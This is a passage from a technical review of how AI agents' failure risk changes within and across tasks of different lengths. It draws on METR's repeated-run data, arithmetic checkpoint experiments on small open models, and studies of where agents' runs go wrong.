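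METR measured these errors on tasks that had both a researcher's advance estimate and at least one successful human attempt. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If all lengths had errors of this size, a constant hazard rate would give a κ of about 0.73. Lengths measured from human attempts are more accurate, particularly when METR can average several people's times. With two successful attempts per task, the errors would lower κ only to about 0.9.

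METR had to estimate the lengths of most of the longest tasks, and the largest estimates tend to be too high. The suite contains fewer 40-hour tasks than 10-hour ones, so a task recorded as 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that was overestimated than a longer one that was underestimated. Agents therefore do better on the longest recorded tasks than they would if the lengths were right, which makes the right-hand side of the curve too flat.

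More careful timing would remove this effect but not the real differences in difficulty between tasks. Timing errors can also hide a rising hazard rate. METR's correction for these errors, which made Claude Opus 4.6's curve steeper, therefore also raises Zhao's lower limit on k.

### Failures on easy tasks

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, for instance by misreading an instruction. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one hour, but also a 1% chance of failing any task regardless of its length. This extra risk hardly affects its success rate on long tasks, but it raises its failure rate on five-second tasks from 0.1% to 1.1%.

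The fitted κ depends on the lengths of the tasks compared. A Weibull curve through this agent's success rates on 15-minute and one-hour tasks has a κ of 0.97. If the shorter tasks last one minute, κ is 0.85, and if they last five seconds, it is 0.63. A 1% chance of a careless mistake is therefore enough to produce the typical κ of an AI agent if the suite includes very short tasks and they have enough influence on the fit.

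METR's test with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that easy tasks can have this much influence on a real fit. The agent's original horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6. Giving it perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes changes the horizons, which then correspond to a β between 0.9 and 1. A Weibull curve of matching steepness would have a κ of roughly 0.7 instead of 0.43. Failures on short tasks therefore explain most of the difference between this agent's unusually flat curve and earlier agents' curves.

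The few-second SWAA tasks are probably not the main cause, since METR found that leaving them out changed its horizons by less than 10%. The failures that matter most are more likely to be on HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes, some of which may be hard for their length.

Unlike the other explanations, careless mistakes may mean that the hazard rate really does fall within a task. If an agent misreads the instructions at the start, its risk is high at first and lower afterwards, and Hamilton's description of a task's dangerous early stage would be partly right. But that early risk would be over within seconds or minutes of task length, so it would give no reason to expect an agent that has survived three hours to be safer in the fourth hour than in the third. And if the failures come from faulty tasks or scoring errors instead, they are not evidence of when an agent goes wrong.

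## What repeated runs of the same task add

A fitted κ doesn't determine how the hazard rate changes within a task, but each possibility requires a different amount of variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR ran most agents several times on each task, so researchers can measure that variation. If an agent nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty for that agent, and they differ less if its results change from run to run.

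### Agreement between runs

Suppose an agent succeeds at half of one-hour tasks. If every such task gives it an even chance, two runs at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it can always do half of the tasks and never the other half, two runs will both succeed 50% of the time. A single run per task gives a 50% success rate either way. In general, if p is the agent's chance of success at a particular task,

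average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The left-hand side is the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed. Subtracting the square of the ordinary success rate leaves the variance of p between tasks.

Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much their chance of success varies from task to task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial auditing, reports results for eight runs per task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs 16% of the time and Kimi K3 almost never did. If each model had a 29% chance on every task, it would have passed two runs out of two 8% of the time. The actual rates were 21% for GLM-5.2 and 17% for Kimi K3, so difficulty varied across tasks for both models, and more for GLM-5.2. Because both models attempted the same tasks, this variation depends on the agent as well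 as the tasks.

METR's agents are also very consistent when they repeat a task. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs in the enlarged suite by AI model and task, and found that in 83% of the groups, either every run succeeded or every run failed. That figure would have been only about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a logistic curve gives for tasks of those lengths.

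One AI model may be better than others at a particular task, so Nguyen and Fithian let each model's chance of success vary around what the task's shared difficulty predicts. They used the resulting correlation to give less weight to repeated runs, which partly duplicate each other. They did not study how the hazard rate changes within a task.

### From agreement to the shape inside a task

Zhao derived a simple relation between the within-task shape k and the rate at which two runs both succeed. In the frailty model, one run at a task with frailty Z succeeds with probability p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If the two runs are independent once we know the task, the chance that both succeed is

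p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is also the chance of success in a single run at a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Write S₂(t) for the average rate at which two runs both succeed at tasks of length t. If frailty has the same distribution at every length, averaging over tasks gives

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t)

To succeed at the same task twice, an agent must survive its cumulative hazard twice. If the hazard rate is constant, a task twice as long has twice the cumulative hazard, so an agent succeeds in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task. The cumulative hazard doubles at less than twice the task length if the hazard rate rises during a task, and at more than twice the length if the rate falls.

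The table shows the formula's results for a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour. All three rows have the same single-run success rates.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard rate within each task | Both runs succeed at a one-hour task | Task length at which one run succeeds as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 33% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 36% | 2 hours |
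| 2 | Rises | 43% | 1 hour 25 minutes |

No value of k below 0.8 can produce this curve. At 0.8, the agent's chances of success at different one-hour tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. As k increases, more of these chances are close to 0 or 100%, and the rate at which both runs succeed approaches 50%. That rate differs by only three percentage points between a slightly falling hazard rate and a constant one, so telling them apart takes a large number of tasks.

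METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and had mixed results on another third, which is enough to estimate k roughly by hand. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each mixed task, two runs would both succeed 42% of the time (a third, plus a quarter of a third). On the logistic curve that Zhao fitted to GPT-5's results on the original suite, the 50% horizon is 121 minutes, and the success rate falls to 42% at about 164 minutes, or 1.35 times the horizon. So 2^(1/k) is 1.35, and k is about 2.3. With a constant hazard rate, the ratio would be 2 and both runs would succeed only 32% of the time.

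For r runs, the factor 2^(1/k) becomes r^(1/k). Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 preprint *The reliability gap* includes a measurement for four runs. According to Zhao, the ordinary 50% horizon was on average 2.33 times as long as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On the enlarged suite, the ratio was 2.39. A constant hazard rate would give a ratio of 4, while the measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría was measuring agents' reliability and did not interpret the ratio in terms of hazard rates.

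Testing whether the hazard rate falls does not require assuming a Weibull form. Zhao shows that if the average hazard rate from the start of a task up to t never increases with t, the single-run curve cannot fall to S₂(t) before length 2t. If the curve falls to S₂(t) sooner, the average rate must increase somewhere, although the hazard rate could still fall over part of the task.

### Estimates from METR's runs

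Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases. The original suite supplied 41,629 runs of 170 tasks, and the enlarged suite supplied 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. The two share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent tests. Zhao excluded runs with fatal errors and kept only agents that had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once. This left 33 agents on the original suite and 20 on the enlarged one. Five of the 33 and ten of the 20 had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Zhao calls these the frontier models, though developers have since released much stronger ones.

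For each agent, Zhao fitted METR's logistic curve to the share of successful runs at each task, and then to the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, an agent that succeeded in six runs out of eight has 28 pairs, and both runs succeeded in 15 of them, or 54%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, which is slightly too high because it includes pairing each run with itself. The curve for pairs has the same slope as the curve for single runs but lies to its left. The distance between them, measured in doublings of task length, is 1/k, so if the curves are half a doubling apart, k is 2.

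The table gives results for the frontier models, converted from 1/k to k, with 95% intervals from resampling task families. The last column uses only pairs of runs that METR started at different times, in separate batches. A dash means too few tasks had such pairs.

| Agent | Suite | k from all pairs of runs | k from runs in different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 2.55 (1.46–4.67) | 2.67 (1.31–5.05) |
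| o3 | Original | 2.55 (1.41–5.43) | 2.58 (1.31–5.81) |
| GPT-5 | Original | 3.70 (2.09–8.55) | 3.29 (1.87–8.06) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 2.25 (1.25–4.88) | 2.31 (1.27–6.17) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 4.15 (1.75–26.3) | 4.12 (1.64–33.3) |
| Claude 4 Opus | Enlarged | 1.35 (0.93–1.95) | 1.49 (0.84–2.72) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Enlarged | 1.77 (1.21–2.75) | – |
| o3 | Enlarged | 1.94 (1.18–3.48) | 2.16 (1.14–4.67) |
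| Gemini 3 Pro | Enlarged | 2.05 (1.25–3.72) | – |
| GPT-5 | Enlarged | 2.16 (1.31–3.77) | 2.24 (1.22–4.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 2.80 (1.80–4.76) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Enlarged | 1.93 (1.18–3.65) | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Enlarged | 1.86 (1.09–3.29) | 1.93 (1.04–3.68) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | 1.88 (1.08–3.42) | 1.75 (0.95–3.64) |
| GPT-5.2 | Enlarged | 2.24 (1.01–5.03) | – |

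All five intervals for k on the original suite are above 1, and so are nine of the ten on the enlarged suite, all but Claude 4 Opus's. Most of the estimates on the enlarged suite are close to 2. If the prefix assumption holds, k = 2 means the second half of a task carries three times the risk of the first half. Weibull curves matched to the same agents' single-run results have κ between 0.44 and 0.73, which would mean the second half is safer. In the frailty model, differences between tasks account for all of this contrast.

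With a κ of 0.6 and a k of 2, the frailty model requires more variation between tasks than the Bayesian reanalysis found (a multiple of 7.7 instead of 4.7). This may be partly because the reanalysis measured difficulty common to all AI models, while repeated runs by one agent also reflect that agent's own strengths and weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian had to add this agent-specific variation to their model.

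### How far the results depend on the choice of tasks

Zhao repeated the estimates with different subsets of tasks and runs and different weights. In 626 combinations of agent and method, and another 43 that used only runs from different batches or different days, the interval for k was never entirely below 1. So there is no sign in these data that the hazard rate falls within tasks. The combinations reuse the same runs, so they are not hundreds of separate findings. Many of the intervals also include values on both sides of 1, so a slightly falling rate remains possible for an agent such as Claude 4 Opus.

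The evidence for a rising hazard rate is less consistent. The table shows how many frontier models had an interval for k entirely above 1 under some of the alternatives.

| Data used | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Runs in different batches only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Without the SWAA tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks of eight minutes or more | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
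| Tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Tasks with human-timed lengths only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Tasks with estimated lengths only | – | 0 of 6 |

Leaving out the SWAA tasks doesn't change the counts, so failures on tasks that take a few seconds don't explain the high values of k. The source of the task lengths matters much more. On the enlarged suite, no frontier model has an interval above 1 when Zhao uses either only the tasks that METR timed with humans or only the tasks with estimated lengths.

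Smaller samples explain some of this. Restricting the data to human-timed tasks removes most of the longest tasks, which strong agents are most likely to fail. The remaining data are less informative, so the intervals widen.

But the estimates also fall. Over all the agents that Zhao could analyse on the enlarged suite, the median k is about 1.5 for the full set of tasks, 1.3 for those timed with humans and 1.0 for those with estimated lengths. Wider intervals alone would not make both subsets give lower values than the full set. A mix of tasks that changes with length could, because most long tasks have estimated lengths and most short tasks have measured ones. If agents do better on one kind than on the other at the same recorded length, the combined success curve is steeper or flatter than either separate curve, and the distance between the single-run and two-run curves changes too. In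 an example Zhao constructed, two kinds of task both have a k of 2, but combining them gives an estimate of 1.4 or 3.1, depending on how their shares change with length.

Zhao thinks errors in the task lengths could also be the cause, but could not determine which explanation was right. The high estimates on the enlarged suite may therefore come partly from combining two sets of tasks. The evidence from the original suite is stronger, because three of the five frontier models still have intervals above 1 when only human-timed tasks are counted.

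Random errors in task lengths would normally make k look too low. They flatten both curves, so the same difference in success rates corresponds to a larger horizontal distance and thus a larger 1/k. When Zhao corrected for errors of the size METR had measured, the median k of the frontier models rose from 1.9 to 2.3 on the enlarged suite and from 2.6 to 2.9 on the original one. The correction is too large if the true lengths instead scatter evenly around the recorded ones.

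### Are the runs independent?

Under the two-run formula, any agreement between runs beyond what their average success rate implies counts as evidence that tasks differ in difficulty. Runs can also agree for other reasons. Tran-Truong and Le point out in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) that repeated runs may share a prompt template or cache state. They suggest comparing the rate at which several runs all succeed with the rate expected from independent runs, and looking for the cause when the difference is large. The size of the difference alone doesn't identify the cause.

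If METR started several runs together and a server fault made all of them fail, the task would look harder than it is. The estimates of k and of the variation between tasks would both be too high. In Zhao's example, a correlation of 0.1 between runs raises the estimate of k from a true value of 2 to about 2.7.

Faults of this kind should mostly affect runs in the same batch, so Zhao made separate estimates from runs in different batches. All five frontier models on the original suite still had intervals above 1. On the enlarged suite, only five of the ten had enough suitable runs, and three of those five had intervals above 1. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower limit of 0.95. The estimates themselves hardly changed for any agent, which suggests that faults shared within a batch did not have a large effect.

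Zhao also tested whether runs in the same batch agree more often than runs in different batches. For the frontier models on the enlarged suite, the estimated extra correlation was −0.11, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.07. It would have to be at least 0.26 to bring any of these agents' estimates of k down to 1, so correlation within batches is unlikely to explain those estimates. On the original suite, the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.82, which is too wide to rule out that explanation, so the case for a rising hazard rate there depends on the runs from different batches. Even those runs would give too high a k if something other than difficulty made results agree across batches.

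### Is METR's logistic curve close enough?

The estimates also depend on success rates following a log-logistic curve, because Zhao measures the distance between two fitted curves of that form. The logistic curve's poor fit between two and 30 minutes mostly affects GPT-4-era models, whose 50% horizons fall in or near that range. For the strongest models that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the logistic curve nearly matches their more flexible curves, so the problem is probably small for the frontier models.

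When Zhao replaced the logistic curve with one that only has to fall as tasks get longer, every interval for k included 1. The intervals were too wide to show whether the hazard rate rises. METR's data can therefore support a k above 1 only with some assumption about the shape of the curve.

Sets of three runs provide another check. If the frailty model and the logistic curve are both right, k should be the same whether it is estimated from how often all three runs succeed or from how often both of two runs succeed. The two estimates differed significantly for one of the ten frontier models on the enlarged suite and none of the five on the original suite. But across all 20 agents on the enlarged suite, they differed significantly for five, when chance alone would produce about one. The frailty model seems to describe the strongest agents better than the weaker ones.

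### Is difficulty unrelated to length?

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2027, reaches a similar conclusion about METR's data. Zhao, who learned of the paper only after posting a first version of the analysis, reports that it uses repeated runs to estimate how frailty is distributed, without assuming a particular form for the distribution. The corrected Weibull shapes are above 1. When Zhao tested this method on simulated data, the estimates tended to be too high and the intervals missed the true value in two of four tests, so the exact values of the corrected shapes are less reliable than the finding that they are above 1.

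The two analyses were done independently, but they use the same runs and both assume that the distribution of difficulty is the same at every task length. The submission shows that if doubling a task's length also makes it 2^g times as hard per minute, the cumulative hazard of a whole task is proportional to t^(k+g) instead of t^k, and both methods estimate k + g. If g is 1, an agent with a constant hazard rate within every task (k = 1) will appear to have a k of 2, which is close to the typical estimate on the enlarged suite.

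Long tasks could easily be harder in this way. An eight-hour programming task may begin with a larger code base and a longer list of requirements than a one-hour task, and these could cause trouble from the first minute. According to the submission, its assumption cannot be checked with this kind of data because each task has only one length.

The way researchers select tasks can also create a link between difficulty and length. The method needs at least two runs per task, so if METR had repeated hard tasks more often when they were long, the estimates would be biased. Dropping tasks that every agent or no agent solves also biases the estimates, even though such tasks may seem uninformative. In Zhao's simulations, dropping them raised the estimate of 1/k by between 0.15 and 0.32, which would make a k of 2 look like 1.2 to 1.5.

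Mahendrakar's October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, argues that constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts of failure describe different levels of the same data. The choice between them hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons but matters for every forecast at high reliability. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar recommends that benchmark designers publish the distribution of success rates across individual tasks and create versions of realistic tasks that differ only in length. METR's repeated runs already supply the distributions. With versions of different lengths, researchers could check whether an agent gets through the first hour of a long task as often as it completes the same work as a separate one-hour task.

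## Failure rates measured step by step within a task

Researchers can measure a hazard rate directly if they know when each run went wrong. METR's scores don't show this, but on some simple tasks a program can check every step. Zhao used such a task to test the prefix assumption, which must hold for either κ or k to describe what happens inside a task.

### What the prefix assumption requires

Under the prefix assumption, an agent's chance of getting the first steps of a task right doesn't depend on how many steps follow. Let P(s | c) be the chance that a run is still correct after s steps of a c-step task. For any two lengths c and c′, the assumption is

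P(s | c) = P(s | c′) for every s up to the shorter length

End-of-task results give only P(c | c), the chance that an agent completes every step of a task of a given length. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 30% of 48-step tasks. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | First 24 steps of a 48-step task | Last 24 steps, if the first 24 are right | All 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
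| Prefix assumption holds | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| Prefix assumption fails | 55% | 55% | 30% |

In the top row, the cumulative hazard is 0.11 over the first half of the long task and 1.10 over the second, so the second half is ten times as risky. In the bottom row, both halves are equally risky, and the long task is harder from the start. If we assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, the two final success rates give a within-task shape k of 3.5. This is correct for the top row but wrong for the bottom row, where the hazard rate is constant during the long task.

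Zhao proves that this problem is general. If no task becomes easier to complete when it is made longer, a single survival curve can pass through its success rates at all lengths. A model that satisfies the prefix assumption then fits the results perfectly whether or not the assumption is true, so more data of the same kind would not help test it.

End-of-task results can refute the assumption in a few cases. The simplest is when an agent succeeds more often at the longer version of a task. Repeated runs can reveal others. Suppose an agent always completes half of the 24-step tasks and never the other half, but has a 50% chance on every 48-step task. Its success rate is 50% at both lengths, which looks compatible with the assumption. But if the agent attempts each task twice, both attempts succeed 50% of the time on the short tasks and only 25% of the time on the long ones. If lengthening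 a task never raised its chance of success, equal averages would require every task to keep the same chance, and the two-run rates would also be equal.

The more likely violation is that longer tasks have harder early steps. This usually leaves no such evidence, because it only makes the success rate fall faster as tasks get longer.

### What checkpoints can test

A checkpoint is a fixed step at which researchers record whether a run is still correct. If the first 24 steps of a long task have the same content as a 24-step task, a checkpoint at step 24 shows whether agents get through those steps as often in the long task as in the short one.

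Researchers can use different instances of the task at each length, but they may then miss cases where extra length makes the early steps harder in some instances and easier in others without changing the overall distribution of success rates. Running each instance at both lengths shows how much its score changes and allows an exact test. If length makes no difference, an instance's score is as likely to be higher at one length as at the other, so researchers can randomly flip the signs of the differences thousands of times and count how often the average is at least as large as the observed one.

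Checkpoints also show how risk changes during a run, without any prefix assumption. If the second half of a 48-step instance is no riskier than the first, the chance of completing it is at least the square of the chance of getting through 24 steps. An average success rate below this bound means that at least some instances are riskier in the second half.

### The same 24 steps in short and long tasks

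Zhao's task is a chain of arithmetic, with a prompt taken from Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. The model receives a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, a and b. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second:

x_k = a_k·x_(k−1) + b_k

If the current value is 3 and the next coefficients are 2 and 1, the new value is 7. Zhao chose the lists so that every value is a single digit. The model must report every value, so a program can find the first wrong one. Each 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task.

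Zhao ran four experiments and chose the main tests for each before seeing its results. Three used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. Both models reasoned in writing before answering. Each experiment had 100 new instances, and the model attempted each instance eight times at each length.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 instances, better on 17 and equally well on 18. The other experiments also found a gap.

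| Experiment | Lengths compared | Gap on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first experiment | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7–20.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, second experiment, same sampling settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8–18.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, second experiment, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3–17.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, third experiment, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1–14.1) |
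| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0–36.7) |

The gpt-oss-20b tasks were longer because that model made no mistakes in the first 24 steps of 48-step tasks in a preliminary trial. Part of its gap comes from 69 of the 800 runs at 96 steps, which never produced a readable answer and which Zhao counted as failures. Even if all 69 had got the first 48 steps right, the gap would still be at least 22.8 points.

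With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did almost equally well in the first 18 steps of the 24-step and 48-step tasks. Of the runs that reached step 19, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% did when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates already differed in steps 25 to 30, at 1.6% in the 48-step task and 7.2% in the 96-step task.

### Why the early steps became harder

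In a 48-step task, the model receives longer lists and has to report more values than in a 24-step task. In the third experiment, Zhao separated these two differences by sometimes giving Qwen3-8B lists for 48 steps but asking for only the first 24 values.

The longer lists alone lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The request for only 24 values needed an extra sentence in the prompt, which seemed to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, so the total drop was 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for more values accounted for 11.4.

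The longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, so Qwen3-8B was far below the limit of what it could read. It may have picked coefficients from the wrong place in the list. Zhao examined 100 runs that first went wrong in steps 19 to 24 of a 48-step task. In 74 of them, a coefficient one or two places from the correct one would explain the wrong value. But with single-digit values, some of these matches must be coincidences. In a larger set of 1,066 errors, 727 matched a nearby coefficient and 402 matched one five or six places away. The longer lists also led the model to write 42% more text, which could itself have caused errors.

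This can happen even when the steps don't depend on each other. Zhao also gave the model 24 or 48 separate expressions with all the numbers filled in, so it needed neither the lists nor its previous answer. Accuracy on the first 24 was 99.9% when there were only 24 expressions and 3.6 percentage points lower when there were 48.

### How risk changed during a run

The hazard rate also rose within runs. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got through the first half of the 48-step tasks 72% of the time. If the second half had been no riskier, it would have completed at least 51% of the tasks. The expected rate is somewhat higher after allowing for differences between instances, and the actual rate was 49.5 points below it. For gpt-oss-20b on 96-step tasks, the shortfall was 13.2 points. These averages show that risk grew for some instances, though not necessarily for most of them or at every step.

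Both effects in the two-row table can occur together, with the second half of a long task riskier than the first, and the first half harder than it would be in a short task. When k is estimated from final results, both effects are counted as rising risk. In the first experiment, the two-run method that Zhao applied to METR's data gave a k of about 7.4 from final results at the two lengths, but 3.8 from checkpoints within the 48-step runs. If METR's longer tasks also have harder early steps, the k of about 2 estimated from its repeated runs is too high.

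Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate in each block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. The fresh start halved the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Using this method in practice would require a way to check the intermediate value, since a new task that starts from a wrong number will produce wrong answers.

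The experiments tested two small open models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or an environment to act in. Nobody knows how 48 arithmetic steps compare with hours of human work. The size of the effects is also uncertain. In 24-step tasks, the failure rate in steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in one set of instances and 5.4% in another. Zhao kept dated plans and file fingerprints but did not deposit them with an outside registry.

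Even so, the results show that the prefix assumption can fail badly on a task designed to make the early steps identical. METR's tasks are not designed this way, so there is less reason to expect the assumption to hold for them. Benchmark designers could use checkpoints to test the assumption on tasks with comparable beginnings, without running every instance at two lengths. When Zhao split the 100 instances at random and used each half at only one length, the test detected the effect in all 200 splits of the second experiment's data and in 76% of the splits of the third experiment's data.

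### Other experiments with repeated steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the error rate per turn rose as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

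To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Smaller models also did worse at turn 100 than at the start when the history was entirely correct, so a longer context itself reduced accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history but still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show it, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

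These two causes affect a hazard rate differently, because a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed. If one mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning comes too late to matter. The relevant result is then the one with a correct history, in which the rate rose for small models and stayed nearly level for large models over 100 turns. If agents can make small mistakes without failing the task, as they often can in real work, self-conditioning raises the risk that a later mistake will ruin it. Self-conditioning is unlikely to explain Zhao's results, since those models reasoned before answering and Zhao timed only the first error.

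Whether the error rate rises can also depend on what the model has to do at each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

- The counter never went wrong in 8,000 steps.
- The rate of first errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step.
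- The rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The increase in failures came from codes the model had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the task, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats. The model did not get worse at recognising codes from five or 40 steps earlier. Later steps were therefore harder because the model had more codes to remember and could confuse more of them.

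Serval also tested recovery by adding ten to the counter in the model's record of its own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number without detecting the error. When Serval added a reminder of the correct value before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other leading models of 2025 on simple tasks of varying length, such as adding long numbers or replacing each letter in a string with the next one. A constant error rate per step fitted none of the 19 accuracy curves, because accuracy stayed high at first and then collapsed. The Weibull curve, called a "stretched exponential" in the paper, fitted best on 14 of them, with a shape above 1.

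This is the opposite of the κ below 1 in METR's data. One likely reason is that a computer generated all the problems at each length in the same way, so they differed much less in difficulty than METR's tasks do. But Hou and colleagues scored only complete answers, so we cannot tell from their results whether the error rate rises during a problem or is higher throughout longer problems. Their preferred formula in fact makes the error rate depend on the problem's total length.

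They also tried splitting one of the tasks, multiplying long strings of quantum operators, into pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% chance of a correct answer at a length of about 80 when the task was left whole, 136 when it was split in two and 155 when it was split in three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when combining correct pieces.

Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation for such collapses. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens. On their account, these small errors build up with length, and the model gives a wrong answer when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise level r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With q = 2, the accuracy at length c is

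a(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

If accuracy is 50% at a given length, it is 94% at half that length and 16% at twice that length. A constant hazard rate would give 71% and 25%. The implied hazard rate rises from zero, peaks just before the 50% length and then falls. The formula averages over easier and harder inputs, so the fall does not mean that later steps are safer. The general formula fitted well for most of eight tasks and three models, but it failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers told the model which method to use.

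Two other benchmarks give less consistent results. *LongProc*, which tests models on long outputs produced by following a procedure, usually found more errors per entry in longer outputs, though Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a constant rate on two tasks (*LongProc*, 2025). *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) measured how much of an arithmetic procedure ten models completed before their first mistake. The average was 89% of the steps in five-step procedures and 28% in 95-step ones. A constant error rate that matches the 89% would give about 25% for the 95-step procedures, so the rate seems almost level. But a direct comparison of the steps with a program's output gave 95% and 36%. A constant rate would give 47% instead of 36%, so on this measure the error rate is higher in longer procedures.

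The case for a falling failure rate comes mainly from *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which draws on earlier research. It argues that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, where the model makes a real choice. The context increasingly determines the remaining tokens, so their error rate approaches zero, and the model can correct some earlier mistakes as it writes. An agent's hazard rate would fall during a task if it made most of its key decisions early, but not if new decisions kept coming at a steady pace, as in debugging a complex system.

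### Where real agents go wrong

Records of agents' failures may suggest that risk is high early in a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on web research and question answering. They used a language model to find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run. They also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

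Failed runs can go wrong early even when the hazard rate is constant, so early mistakes alone do not imply a falling rate. If the rate is constant and agents complete half of the tasks, the median failed run goes wrong 42% of the way through. If agents complete only 2.5% of the tasks, the median is 18%, because few runs last long enough to fail late. A collection of failures is likely to include many tasks this hard.

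Failing can also make a run longer, which makes the mistake appear earlier relative to the run's length. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where some code was. It sent the question to the wrong person and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run had 98 agent actions, so the mistake came in the first fifth. If the agent had given up at once, the same mistake would have been near the end.

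In the same 88 runs, the median gap between a mistake and its visible effect was 67% of the run. An agent that has worked for three hours without an obvious problem may therefore already have made the mistake that will ruin the task. This makes it harder to predict success from a falling hazard rate, because the higher chances of finishing calculated from κ apply only to agents that are still on course, and an observer often cannot tell which agents those are.

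Wang and colleagues found little recovery from fatal mistakes. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents' own records contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, so it came back. No response fully removed the effects of the original mistake. Agents did repair some other errors. In 11 of the 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the fatal mistake later than human reviewers had, usually because the agent had fixed the error that the reviewers chose and then failed for a different reason.

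Self-conditioning may contribute to these failures. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that agents had repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They warn that judging whether a step in such tasks is correct is often subjective.

Both analyses include only failed runs, so they leave out every case in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and finished the task. To estimate a real agent's hazard rate, researchers would also need to read its successful runs step by step and count how many runs were still on course at each point.
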